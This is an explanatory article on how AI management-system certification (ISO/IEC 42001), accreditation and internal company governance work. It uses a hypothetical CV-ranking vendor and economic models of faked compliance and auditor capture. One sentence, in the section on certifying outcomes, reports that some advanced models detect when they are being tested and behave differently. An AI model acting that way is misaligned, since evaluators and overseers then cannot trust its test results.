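# Certification and Internal Governance of AI in Companies: What They Verify and Whether They Change Practice

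## How AI certificates and internal governance work

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence have two main ways to show that they do so responsibly. They can ask an outside body to check their practices or products and issue a certificate, or they can govern the work themselves, with written rules, review committees and people whose job includes raising objections. Many do both. Neither method is specific to AI. Certification uses procedures developed for factory quality and information security, and the committees resemble those that companies already have for legal compliance and financial risk.

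Suppose a large retailer is thinking of buying a tool that scores job candidates' CVs and ranks them for recruiters. The retailer wants to know whether the ranking treats, say, women and older people fairly, and whether the vendor is run well enough to notice if an update made it unfair. The retailer has no access to the data behind the scores, and a demonstration on twenty CVs would show very little. So the vendor sends a certificate from an auditing firm and a document describing its own governance, including its AI principles, the committee that reviews new features and the manager in charge.

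### Who does the checking

The vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental bodies in Geneva that publish many technical standards jointly. One of these, ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO/IEC, 2020), defines "conformity assessment" as a demonstration that something meets specified requirements and sorts such checks by who carries them out.

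If the vendor checks its own tool and publishes the result, that is a first-party check, and the resulting statement is called a declaration. ISO/IEC still count the check as first-party if the vendor hires a consultant who acts for it and under its control, so an "external review" mentioned in a sales brochure may still be the vendor's own check. The retailer could also do a second-party check by sending a questionnaire, asking for test data or visiting the vendor. A customer has good reason to be strict, but it may lack the skill, and the vendor would have to repeat the process with each new customer. A third-party check comes from a body that is independent of the vendor and has no interest in using the tool, and only such a body's statement counts as certification.

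ISO/IEC defines a requirement as a need or expectation that someone has stated, which limits all of these checks. If nobody wrote down that the tool must treat older candidates fairly, an auditor can find full conformity even if the tool marks them down.

### The chain of trust

The retailer has probably never heard of the auditing firm either, so it needs a reason to believe the firm. The certification system provides one by having each party checked by another.

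Committees of experts at ISO and IEC wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known standard for AI certificates, which lists what an organisation should have in place to manage its AI work. ISO itself does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with one, so a vendor that advertises itself as "certified by ISO" is misdescribing its certificate.

A certification body, usually a private firm such as the British Standards Institution (BSI), carries out the audit. Its auditors read the vendor's documents, interview staff and sample records, and the certification body then decides whether to issue the certificate. It later returns for surveillance audits and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. A separate standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), forbids certification bodies to advise their clients on AI management, perform the clients' internal audits or outsource the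 certification work. Each auditor needs four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, but only one year related to AI systems. The vendor may withhold confidential material such as source code and raw data. The certification body must then judge whether it can audit properly without that material, and call off the audit if it can't.

Accreditation is the check on certification bodies. In the United Kingdom, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) assesses whether a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent. Its assessors review the body's files and sit in on live audits at clients' premises. Accreditation authorities in turn evaluate one another, with no final authority above them. A new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, took over this worldwide system on 1 January 2026, along with the arrangement under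 which one country's accreditation counts in others, according to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2025).

The retailer can look the certificate up in a public database, IAF CertSearch, or ask the certification body directly. It should check, because accreditation is optional. A certification body can audit the vendor and sell it a certificate even if no authority has ever examined that body. ISO advises companies that an unaccredited body is not necessarily disreputable, but the retailer then has only the body's own word that it is competent.

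The vendor pays the certification body for the audit, and the certification body pays the accreditation authority. UKAS's *Accreditation costs* estimates that a small certification body would pay £1,796 to apply, about £11,400 for the first assessment and about £10,200 for each of the next three years, at 2026–27 prices. These estimates come from an example about small-scale energy generation, not AI. ISO (2025) also charges 159 Swiss francs for the standard ISO/IEC 42006. The retailer, who relies on the certificate, and the job candidates don't pay for any of this directly.

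ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, calls the client's payment to the certification body "a potential threat to impartiality" (ISO/IEC, 2015). Under the standard, the client still chooses and pays the auditor, but the certification body must document its conflicts of interest, show how it reduces them, and refuse the work where a relationship is too close, as when its own subsidiary asks for a certificate.

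Dynascale, a real technology group on the Isle of Man, resembles the imaginary vendor. It sells AI and workforce-management systems to retailers, hospitality firms and others, and one of its businesses is called Dynamic HR. Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) reports that the group obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the British Assessment Bureau, and that the auditors raised no non-conformances, which are failures to meet one of the standard's requirements. Auditors look only at a sample, so ISO/IEC warn in the general rulebook that an audit does not guarantee complete conformity. The clean result means that the auditors found nothing wrong in what they sampled, measured against rules for managing AI. That may well be a good sign about how the group is run, but a customer learns nothing from it about how well any of the products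 performs.

### Kinds of certificate, and documents that resemble them

Dynascale's certificate is a management-system certificate, which applies to an organisation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that such a certificate attests that the organisation has a documented, audited process for identifying and treating AI risks, but not that any particular system is "safe, lawful or fair". ISO/IEC require certification bodies to print on each AI certificate that it does not authorise the labelling of products.

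That sentence appears on the certificate that Auditdata (2026), a company in Copenhagen, received in April 2026. The scope line sets out the part of the organisation and the AI systems that a certificate covers. Auditdata's covers the use of AI "to support software development, operation, and continual improvement of products", in consulting services and in internal processes. It lists no AI product by name. If the hiring vendor's certificate had a similar scope, it would cover programmers' use of AI to write code, but might leave out the ranking tool.

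A product certificate would cover the ranking tool itself and would usually rest partly on tests of it. Such certificates are scarcer. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) names IEEE CertifAIEd, a scheme from an engineers' association, as one of the few independent programmes that assess AI systems on ethical criteria. It also finds that the available options do not focus on fairness in particular fields of use, and the retailer asked about fairness in one such field.

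Individuals can hold certificates too. The vendor's head of AI governance may have passed an exam with a company such as PECB. PECB's *About Certification* points to a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17024, for bodies that certify people. Such a certificate is evidence of what the manager knows, but the employer may not follow the manager's advice. ISO/IEC's (2025) draft guide to certification schemes covers products, management systems and persons in separate annexes. The working group behind Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* (2024) recommended joint certificates that combine an audit of the organisation with an assessment of the product.

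A vendor may also have attestation reports, which look like certificates but give an accountant's opinion on a firm's controls. The common example in software is the SOC 2 report, which covers data security, so a vendor with an excellent one may keep candidates' CVs safe but rank them badly. ISO and IEC use "attestation" more broadly, for any statement of conformity, including certificates. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a different kind of accountant's engagement, under the international assurance standard ISAE 3000, that would examine whether a particular AI system keeps to its mandate. The paper contrasts this with ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which is evidence only of the process by which a company governs its systems.

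A test result is only a measurement, such as the difference between men's and women's scores when a tester runs the tool on a given number of CVs. Whether that difference is acceptable depends on a requirement that somebody has to set. Certification adds that requirement and a decision about whether the tool meets it.

Legal approval is a separate matter. The European Union's AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk and requires the provider to complete a conformity assessment before putting one on the market. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes using a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer to self-assess software that reads emotions from faces, and concludes that neither this exercise nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate amounts to compliance with the Act. For hiring tools, the Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, so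 even the legal paperwork would be a declaration by the vendor. The retailer may have to wait for that declaration, because the EU has postponed some of its most demanding duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Anda Bologa notes in an article for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis.

### The company's own governance

Internal governance varies widely between firms, but five parts recur. Principles are a short public list of commitments, such as fairness or human oversight. A review committee looks at proposed products or uses, typically the risky ones, and approves them, changes them or advises against them, depending on its powers. A responsible AI office is the permanent staff who write the detailed rules, train colleagues and help product teams apply the rules. Internal audit checks afterwards whether teams followed the rules, and reports to someone outside those teams.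 A board committee is a group of directors who oversee how senior managers handle these issues.

In ISO and IEC's terms, all of this is first-party checking. This is a weakness because the people doing the checking work for the company they check, but it also has advantages that an outside auditor can't match. A reviewer inside the hiring vendor can read the source code and the complaints, and can object to a feature months before any customer sees it. Certification also overlaps with internal governance, which is much of what an auditor examines for a management-system certificate.

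Firms report having more internal AI governance than before. According to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, the share of businesses with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11% in 2025, and the number of AI governance roles grew by 17%. IAPP's *A view from DC*, citing the same index, adds that companies have been moving responsibility for AI governance from data and analytics teams to dedicated staff. These are survey answers about formal policies and roles. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), which covers almost 3,000 companies, found that disclosure and governance were uneven and that many firms were experimenting with AI faster than they were assigning responsibility for it.

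### A short history

Companies published AI principles years before they could be certified against an AI management standard. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published a list in June 2016, and Google followed in June 2018. The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) interviewed experts from fields such as aerospace, cybersecurity and medical devices and found that certification was consistently among the last governance tools to mature. When CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) appeared that July, ISO/IEC 42001 was still awaiting approval. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023, and it was the first AI management standard that offered companies a certificate. Late in 2024 BSI announced that it had been accredited to certify companies against the standard, a month after issuing its first such certificate,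 to KPMG Australia. UKAS also gave its own first accreditation for the standard to BSI, on 17 November 2025 according to BSI (2025). Earlier that year UKAS had listed seven certification bodies close to accreditation and twelve more at earlier stages. By the second half of 2026, CEPA reports, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all held certificates. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications of language models, nonetheless calls the evidence on adoption thin, given how recently accredited certification began.

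### Four questions

A certificate, an accountant's report and a committee's charter are hard to compare directly, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each: whether the rule exists, whether the company follows it, whether the AI system behaves as claimed, and how the people affected fare.

Suppose the hiring vendor has a rule that it will test every new version of the ranking tool for differences between men and women before release. The first question is whether the rule exists, and the retailer can answer it in an afternoon by asking for the policy and reading it. The second is whether the vendor follows the rule. Somebody has to list last year's releases, perhaps twelve, and look for a test report that predates each one. If only nine turn up, the vendor follows its rule most of the time. The third is whether the tool does what the vendor claims, which requires running it. The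 vendor claims that equal shares of men and women land in the top half of the ranking, so a tester feeds in several thousand CVs and counts. Suppose the claim holds, but the retailer's recruiters phone only the first ten people in the ranking, and eight of them are men. Women still get fewer interviews, even though the vendor has followed its rule and the tool does what the vendor claimed.

A good or bad answer to one question is weak evidence about the next. For example, a small vendor with no written policy may still sell a fair tool. A management-system audit covers the first two questions, using sampling for the second. A product certificate can address the third if it is based on tests. The vendor's own reviewers could in principle address all four, but for the last they would need the retailer's records of who got interviews and jobs.

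## Theory: when a certificate should change behaviour and when it should not

### Why careful work may go unrewarded

Suppose ten vendors offer the retailer CV-ranking tools, and all promise fairness. Five tested their tools thoroughly and five barely tested them. The retailer can't tell which are which, so it will pay any of them only what an average tool is worth. The careful vendors can't recover the cost of testing at that price. Some test less and others leave the market, so the average tool gets worse, and the retailer is right to offer less next time.

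*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes this process in the market for used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car. Akerlof assumes that quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so both could gain from the sale of any car. But only the owner knows the quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the best of those cars also drop out, and the average car is then worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so no cars are sold. Akerlof argues that this loss of honest trade is a major cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

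*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to AI. When buyers can't tell good systems from bad ones with the same marketing, they discount every claim equally, so a firm that pays for safety teams and adversarial testing can't charge more for its system.

Real buyers are less consistent than that. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 people thirty small tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews. Participants could answer each one themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, or "lemons", 15%. Without any information about the systems, participants used them too little when three of the ten were lemons and too much when nine were. Other participants saw an accuracy label, though a third of the lemons also scored well on it. They used AI about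 as often but chose lemons less, and they earned more when three or six of the ten systems were lemons. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Even a flawed label can therefore help buyers, though apparently least in the worst markets. However, the experimenters assigned the labels, so no seller could fake one.

In principle, careful vendors could simply publish their test results. If buyers can verify the results and publishing costs nothing, the best vendor will publish to avoid being judged as average, then the next best will do the same, until buyers take silence as a bad sign. Erlei and colleagues note that this process often stops partway because sellers publish flattering figures and withhold the rest. Candour can also hurt a vendor. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a vendor that documents its tool's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs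 and competitors a list of them, while a competitor that publishes little avoids that risk.

Akerlof lists several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. A brand works because disappointed customers stop buying, but they first have to notice that something is wrong. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) explains why this is hard with AI. Bias is a "credence attribute", which outsiders can detect only by observing many decisions. Whether the vendor tested its tool before release is a "Potemkin attribute", which nobody can establish without inside information. A certification body can collect more observations than any one customer and ask to see the vendor's records.

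### When faking pays

A certificate is informative only if careless vendors don't get it too. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) worked out the condition for education. Some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers can't tell them apart before hiring. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A more productive worker spends 0.75 on education and keeps 1.25, which is more than the 1 he would earn without it. A less productive worker would spend 1.5 and keep only 0.5, so he doesn't get the education. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and employers would learn nothing.

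In Spence's example, studying makes nobody more productive. A certificate could likewise identify the vendors that were already careful, which would help the retailer choose without changing any vendor's practice. Practice changes only if a careless vendor would rather start doing the work than go without the certificate or try to fake its way through the audit.

In this invented example, a certificate earns a vendor 100. The required practices cost 70 and the audit costs 20, so a vendor that adopts the practices gains 10. A vendor that does not seek certification gains nothing. A vendor that fakes compliance writes the documents but skips the practices. It passes the audit with probability q, so its average gain is 100q − 20.

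Faking beats abstaining once q exceeds 0.2, and it beats complying once q exceeds 0.3. Both thresholds matter because vendors' costs differ. A vendor that would have to spend 90 on the required practices would lose 10 by complying, so it would choose between faking and abstaining.

If a vendor caught faking also loses 100, through a fine or cancelled contracts, its average gain from faking becomes 100q − 20 − 100(1 − q), or 200q − 120. The thresholds rise, so faking beats abstention only if q is above 0.6 and beats compliance only if q is above 0.65.

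| Chance that a faker passes (q) | Gain from complying | Average gain from faking, no penalty | Average gain from faking, penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | −10 | −100 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 5 | −70 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 50 | 20 |

In general, complying beats faking when the chance of being caught, 1 − q, is greater than C / (W + P), where C is the cost of the real practices, W is what the certificate earns and P is the penalty. The audit fee drops out because compliers and fakers both pay it. Adding the penalty lowers the share of fakers the auditor has to catch from 70% to 35%. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models the same choice between honest improvement, faking and abstaining for applicants who face an automated decision. It assumes that applicants know the odds of detection in advance, which a vendor facing its first AI audit may not.

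The penalty for failing an audit is harder to find in practice than in a model. If a vendor can fail in private and apply again, a failure costs it only the fee. A faker that passes each audit with probability q and keeps applying until it passes pays for 1/q audits on average. It then does better than an honest vendor once q exceeds about 0.22, instead of 0.3.

Auditors also sometimes fail careful vendors by mistake, whereas the example assumes that careful vendors always pass. Without that assumption, a careful vendor will apply only if its chance of passing is above 90%, or above 95% if there is a penalty of 100 for failing. A severe penalty combined with a careless auditor could therefore deter the careful vendors that the certificate was meant to reward.

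The certificate's value also depends on what buyers think of the vendors that already have it. Suppose buyers hear that many holders are fakers, and the value falls from 100 to 80. With no penalty, a careful vendor now loses 10 by taking part and drops out, while a faker with an even chance of passing still gains 20 on average, which creates a lemons problem among certified vendors.

### An auditor who needs the client

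The auditor's thoroughness largely determines q, and the vendor chooses and pays the auditor. If two certification bodies both charge 20, but the strict one passes 20% of fakers and the lenient one 60%, a faker who faces no penalty breaks even on average at the strict body and gains 40 at the lenient one. A careful vendor gains 10 at either. Unless buyers know the difference and pay more for the strict body's certificate, careful vendors have no reason to prefer it, and the strict body loses the fakers' fees without gaining anything in return. Even without a bribe, an auditor who wants next year's contract may ask for fewer records.

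Cihon and colleagues identified a risk of this kind in a planned Danish labelling scheme for IT security and data ethics. A single organisation, funded by certification fees, was to set the criteria, review applications and perform limited audits. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, add that auditors and the firms they audit can share an interest in looking rigorous. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes certificates for AI systems that act on a user's behalf, warns that certifiers may be incompetent or captured by the firms they certify, and cites the website privacy certifier TRUSTe as a notable case.

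A certification body has a reputation to protect, and an accreditation authority may be monitoring it. But a buyer who can't judge an AI vendor will often be no better at judging the vendor's auditor. Theory alone can't establish how much these pressures matter, so a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed how auditors were chosen and paid is useful evidence. The dispute over Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain compliance reports, also bears on how easily a firm can get a report or certificate without adopting the practices it is meant to verify.

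### Two kinds of decoupling

Cihon and colleagues use "symbol-substance decoupling" for cases where a vendor holds a certificate but doesn't follow the rules behind it. They use "means-ends decoupling" for cases where the vendor follows the rules but the rules don't achieve their purpose. They draw both ideas from management research, particularly Bromley and Powell's 2012 review, *From smoke and mirrors to walking the talk*. The older idea that organisations may adopt formal structures as "myth and ceremony" comes from Meyer and Rowan (1977).

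Cihon and colleagues collect remedies for symbol-substance decoupling that correspond closely to the quantities in the example. They recommend repeated assessments by qualified, independent assessors who gather their own evidence rather than rely on the applicant's documents, which lowers q. They also want a failed assessment to damage the applicant's reputation or lose it business, citing Jahn, Schramm and Spiller (2005), Christmann and Taylor (2006), and Terlaak and King (2006), among others. Finally, they want assessments that are not too burdensome, because otherwise firms that already meet the standard may not apply.

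Studies of ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, found that certified firms were more likely to have environmental management practices, and that firms with those practices had better environmental performance. But these are correlations, and Spence's signalling model would predict them even if certification changed nothing, because cleaner firms could get certified more cheaply.

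Means-ends decoupling is harder to notice because all the records can be in order, as they were when the retailer's recruiters phoned only the first ten names. Cihon and colleagues, following Wijen (2014), describe several ways rules can fail. A rule may be too uniform, as when a standard requires a particular dataset and a better one later becomes available. It may move the harm elsewhere, as when an AI system needs more computing power to meet a performance standard and so uses more energy. The management literature calls this the waterbed effect. A rule may also be so rigid that it stops engineers from adopting a better solution.

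To avoid these mistakes, they suggest relying less on fixed rules and more on changing the firm's culture, so that staff do the right thing when circumstances change. That may well produce better decisions, but it is harder to audit. An auditor can check whether a test report predates a release, but it is much less clear how she would check that engineers have absorbed the values behind the testing rule, so fakers are presumably more likely to pass. Wijen's subtitle refers to "trading off compliance and achievement", and AI standards seem to face the same trade-off.

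In 2021 Cihon and colleagues rated the types of AI certification then available or proposed, drawing on seven programmes and three interviews. They judged that third-party certificates for organisations would do well at describing their holders accurately, but only moderately well at achieving their goals. Self-certification scored low on accuracy, and certificates for individuals scored low on both. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements and predate ISO/IEC 42001.

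### The case for certifying outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to cover results as well as procedures. Their paper, published in July 2026, bears the name of the Digital Trust Council, which promotes digital trust and has one of them as an affiliate. Such a body could be expected to favour the kind of institution the paper argues for.

They see three gaps in current practice. The first is the lemons problem, which also affects investors. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that they cite, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The second is that evaluators mostly test models before release and pay little attention to how systems affect people once in use. Some advanced models can also detect when they are being tested and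 behave differently. The third is that there are many measures of harm but no widely adopted way to show that an AI system has had benefits, such as improving access to a service.

The paper scored ten existing instruments, including standards, laws, benchmarks and labels, and found that none required evidence of benefit to the people a system serves. ISO/IEC 42001 scored "strong" on assurance and "none" on both impact and market signalling. The signalling score looks too harsh, given how readily companies advertise that certificate. The paper proposes a certificate with several levels, somewhat like the LEED ratings for green buildings. The lowest level would use evidence that many responsible firms already produce, and higher levels would require independent evidence of good outcomes.

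They consider the objection that firms lack the means to measure all this. They reply that leading AI developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, so the task is to standardise the evidence and have outsiders verify it. This answer is reasonable for the lowest level but weaker for the higher ones, because they also say that no mature measures of benefit exist. Outcomes also depend on the customer, and the hiring vendor can't control the customer's recruiters.

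In response to the objection that regulation is more legitimate, they agree that law has more democratic authority and enforcement power, but argue that legislation is slow and that certificates can guide buyers in the meantime. In their view, law sets the minimum, standards turn it into technical requirements, and certification verifies that firms meet them. Their example is Connecticut's HB 5222, which the governor signed in June 2026. It creates a pilot programme in which independent organisations assess AI systems against objectives defined by the state. This supports the idea that certification can work alongside law, though here the legislature had to act before the certifiers could start.

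Another objection, which the paper calls perhaps the most practical, is that buyers may care more about price and convenience than about certification. In the worked example, the certificate would then earn much less than 100, and compliance is a loss if it earns less than 90. The paper proposes building certificates into procurement rules, insurance pricing and investors' checks. It notes that the SOC 2 report spread this way after large customers began to require independent evidence of data security from their suppliers.

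### Does a minimum become a ceiling?

Some critics worry that a minimum standard becomes the most that anyone does. Papakonstantinou and colleagues share this worry, which is one reason they want several levels of certification. If a vendor must spend 70 on good practice to pass, and passing earns it 100, a vendor that was spending 85 has a reason to cut back to 70 because the certificate brings in no more money for the extra 15. A vendor that was spending 30 also has a reason to raise its spending to 70. The overall effect depends on how many vendors were above the minimum beforehand and how many were below it.

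Burnat and Davidson model a related problem formally. An AI vendor decides how open to be to outside checks and how much to spend on reducing harm. Customers buy only if the vendor's openness meets a minimum set by procurement or certification rules. The vendor meets this minimum exactly, because further openness costs money and gives regulators more evidence against it. It then reduces harm only as far as the expected penalties justify, which can be much less than would be best for society. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance".

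So their model has a ceiling, but removing the floor would make things worse. A higher floor leads the vendor to reduce harm more, because better evidence makes penalties more likely. With no floor, no independent audits and customers who find it almost impossible to switch, the vendor would do almost nothing about harm. In an illustrative calculation, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. It falls to 37% with a modest floor and customers who are largely locked in, to 27% if switching is easier, and to zero if there are also strong independent audits. These figures are not estimates of any real market, and the model leaves out competition between vendors and long-run reputation, which are the main reasons a firm might choose to exceed the minimum.

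The concern that firms will do no more than a certificate requires is in tension with the lemons argument. If buyers couldn't see careful work before there was a certificate, they weren't rewarding vendors for exceeding the minimum, so a certificate removes little of the vendors' incentive to do more. The danger is greater where firms were already doing more for other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits or pressure from staff, and managers can now cite the certificate as proof that they have done enough.

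## Management-system standards: ISO/IEC 42001 and Europe's EN 18286

ISO/IEC 42001 only partly holds certified firms to the same minimum, whereas the fear that a minimum becomes a ceiling assumes they all share one. The standard fixes the steps a firm must follow, but the firm decides much of the result, including which risks it will tolerate and how good its data must be. Two certified vendors may therefore have made very different commitments. The EU wanted a less flexible standard for its AI Act, and in July 2026 the European standards bodies published a separate one, EN 18286.

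### What the clauses require

*Information technology* (2023), the text of ISO/IEC 42001, sets out its requirements in clauses 4 to 10. The standards for quality and information security use the same clause numbers and much of the same wording, so a firm already certified to either can extend its existing management system to cover AI.

Clause 4, on context, requires the hiring vendor to establish what its AI systems are for, what role it plays (here it develops and sells the tool) and which outside factors matter, such as laws and competitors. The vendor must also identify its "interested parties", a term that includes anyone who is affected by its decisions or believes they are, so job candidates qualify. But the vendor then decides which of their requirements its management system will address, and it could address privacy and leave out fairness. It also sets the system's scope.

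Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy that suits the organisation's purpose and provides a framework for setting objectives. The policy must also commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and improving the management system. A policy can meet these requirements without mentioning fairness.

Clause 6, on planning, contains most of what is specific to AI. The vendor first sets criteria for which risks it will accept. For each risk, it then assesses the possible consequences for the company, individuals and society, and how likely they are, and compares the result with the criteria. To reduce a risk, it chooses controls, such as a test or an approval step. A designated manager approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk. ISO/IEC warn in a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

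The same clause requires an AI system impact assessment, which covers effects on people outside the company. The vendor has to assess how the tool's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. In a good assessment of the ranking tool, the vendor would predict that busy recruiters phone only the people at the top of the list, so that a small difference in scores could become a large difference in interviews. The vendor could then warn its customers before any of them made that mistake. However, the vendor writes the assessment itself, and a less careful vendor might consider only what happens if recruiters use the ranking sensibly.

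The remaining clauses cover how the system is run. Clause 7 deals with staff, money, training, communication and records. Clause 8 requires the vendor to carry out the assessments it planned under clause 6, and clause 9 requires it to monitor the results, audit itself and report to senior managers. If the vendor finds that it has not met a requirement, clause 10 requires it to correct the failure and deal with the cause.

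### The 38 controls

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 contains 38 controls grouped under nine objectives. Firms don't have to use them all, but they must justify including or excluding each one, as Ami Mohandas explains in a post for the association Women in CyberSecurity. The contents list of the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), shows how the controls are divided among the objectives.

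| Area | Number of controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI policies | 3 | Reviewing the AI policy |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Roles; a way for staff to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Records of data, tools and computing |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Effects on individuals, groups and society |
| Life cycle of the AI system | 9 | Verification and validation; event logs |
| Data | 5 | Acquisition, quality and provenance |
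| Information for interested parties | 4 | Telling users about incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Keeping to the intended use |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | Dealing with suppliers |

The vendor first decides which controls it needs based on its own risk assessment, then checks them against Annex A to make sure it hasn't overlooked any. It can also add controls of its own. It lists the controls in a statement of applicability, with reasons for including or excluding them. The vendor can justify excluding a control because its risk assessment found no need for it or because no outside requirement calls for it.

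A retailer that only buys AI tools could reasonably exclude the controls on developing them. The hiring vendor trains its own model, so it would struggle to justify excluding data quality. The vendor may, however, exclude a control for one AI system and keep it for the others.

The statement of applicability is probably more informative to a buyer than the certificate, because it shows what the vendor committed to do. But a vendor only has to make its controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", so the retailer may have to ask for the statement, and a vendor that considers it confidential can refuse.

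### One control at the hiring vendor

The control on data quality requires a firm to document its data requirements and ensure that its data meet them. ISO/IEC define data quality as a match with "the organization's data requirements for a specific context", so the firm itself sets the standard its data must meet.

Suppose the vendor trains its ranking tool on 200,000 old CVs marked with whether the applicant got the job. In its risk assessment, the vendor notes that past recruiters may have favoured younger people and that the tool could copy them. It includes the data-quality control in its statement of applicability and gives this risk as the reason. It then writes a one-page rule that at least 15% of the CVs must come from applicants over fifty and no more than 2% may lack a hiring outcome. An engineer must check both figures before each training run, and the head of data must sign any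 exception.

The auditor asks for the page and a list of the past year's twelve training runs. She picks four and asks for the check report for each, dated before the training started. She may also ask the engineer how he knows the applicants' ages, since many CVs don't state them, and what he did the last time a dataset failed.

The auditor would record a nonconformity if the vendor had no written requirement, if one of the four reports were missing, or if the vendor had trained the tool on data with only 9% of CVs from people over fifty without the head of data's signature. A risk assessment that lists age bias with no control to deal with it would also be a nonconformity, because it would breach clause 6.

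If the vendor did everything on its page, the auditor has much less to object to. She may think 15% is too low and question how the vendor arrived at it, but the standard contains no figure she can hold the vendor to. The rule could also miss bias in past hiring decisions. If recruiters turned down good older applicants for years, the vendor can have plenty of older people's CVs and still train a tool that marks older people down. The data would meet the vendor's requirements because they accurately record the biased decisions. To catch this, the vendor would have to compare the tool's scores for older and younger applicants of similar ability, which comes under a different control, on verification and validation.

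Auditors can also miss failures because they check only a sample. Suppose three of the twelve runs had no check report. An auditor who picks four runs at random has about a 25% chance of seeing only runs with reports. If she picks six, the chance falls to about 9%. Careless vendors benefit from this just as the fakers in the last section do, but a vendor that never checked its data would have to forge its reports.

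### The audit, from first visit to renewal

The general standard ISO/IEC 17021-1 splits the first audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditors mainly read documents, including the policy, the scope, the risk assessments and the statement of applicability. They also check whether the vendor has started its internal audits and management reviews. They then decide whether the vendor is ready for the full audit. If a data-quality rule is missing, the auditors should find this in stage 1, while the vendor still has time to write one.

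In stage 2 the auditors examine whether the vendor does what its documents describe. They ask for the four check reports and interview the engineer. They grade any nonconformity as major or minor. A major one casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, for example if the vendor had checked no data all year. A single missing report would normally be minor. Before issuing the certificate, the certification body must verify that the vendor has fixed every major nonconformity and has an acceptable plan for fixing each minor one. Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision.

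The auditors return at least once each calendar year for a surveillance audit, which is narrower than the first audit. The certificate lasts three years, and the vendor has to pass a renewal audit before it expires. A vendor that retrains its tool every month will release about a dozen versions between visits, and the customer depends on the vendor's own checks of those versions until the auditors return.

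ISO/IEC 42006 adds to these general rules. Its ban on consulting, mentioned earlier, also covers advising clients on information security, data protection or risk management, so a certification body couldn't act as the hiring vendor's external data protection officer. Its staff may teach public courses on AI management but not courses for one client. During an audit they may point out that something could be better, but they may not recommend a particular solution. The ban on performing a client's internal audits applies even if the certification body calls the work an "inspection" or an "assessment".

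The certification body also needs insurance or an equivalent arrangement, in proportion to its clients' turnover. This is meant to cover damage from organisational failures to comply with ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO/IEC distinguish from product liability, so it may not compensate a rejected candidate for an unfair ranking. ISO/IEC 42006 also has a compulsory annex on how much time an audit must take, which limits how far a certification body can compete by offering shorter audits.

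### A certificate for which system?

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a firm sets the boundaries of its own management system. If the firm is part of a larger entity, the standard defines "organization" as only the part within those boundaries and "top management" as the people who run that part, so the group's chief executive need not be involved.

Suppose the hiring vendor has two products, built by different teams: the ranking tool and an assistant that schedules interviews. The vendor sets the scope as "the development and operation of AI scheduling services" and obtains a certificate. The certificate is accurate and carries the company's name, but nobody from the certification body has looked at the ranking tool, its training data or its impact assessment. A salesperson can still tell the retailer that the company "is certified to ISO/IEC 42001", and the retailer will discover that the certificate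 doesn't cover the ranking tool only if it reads the scope line.

A firm may reasonably start with a narrow scope, certifying one product and adding others later. When Amazon Web Services announced its certificate in November 2024, it named four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Customers could therefore see whether the certificate covered the service they used. Auditdata's certificate names no AI product, so its customers have less information about what it covers.

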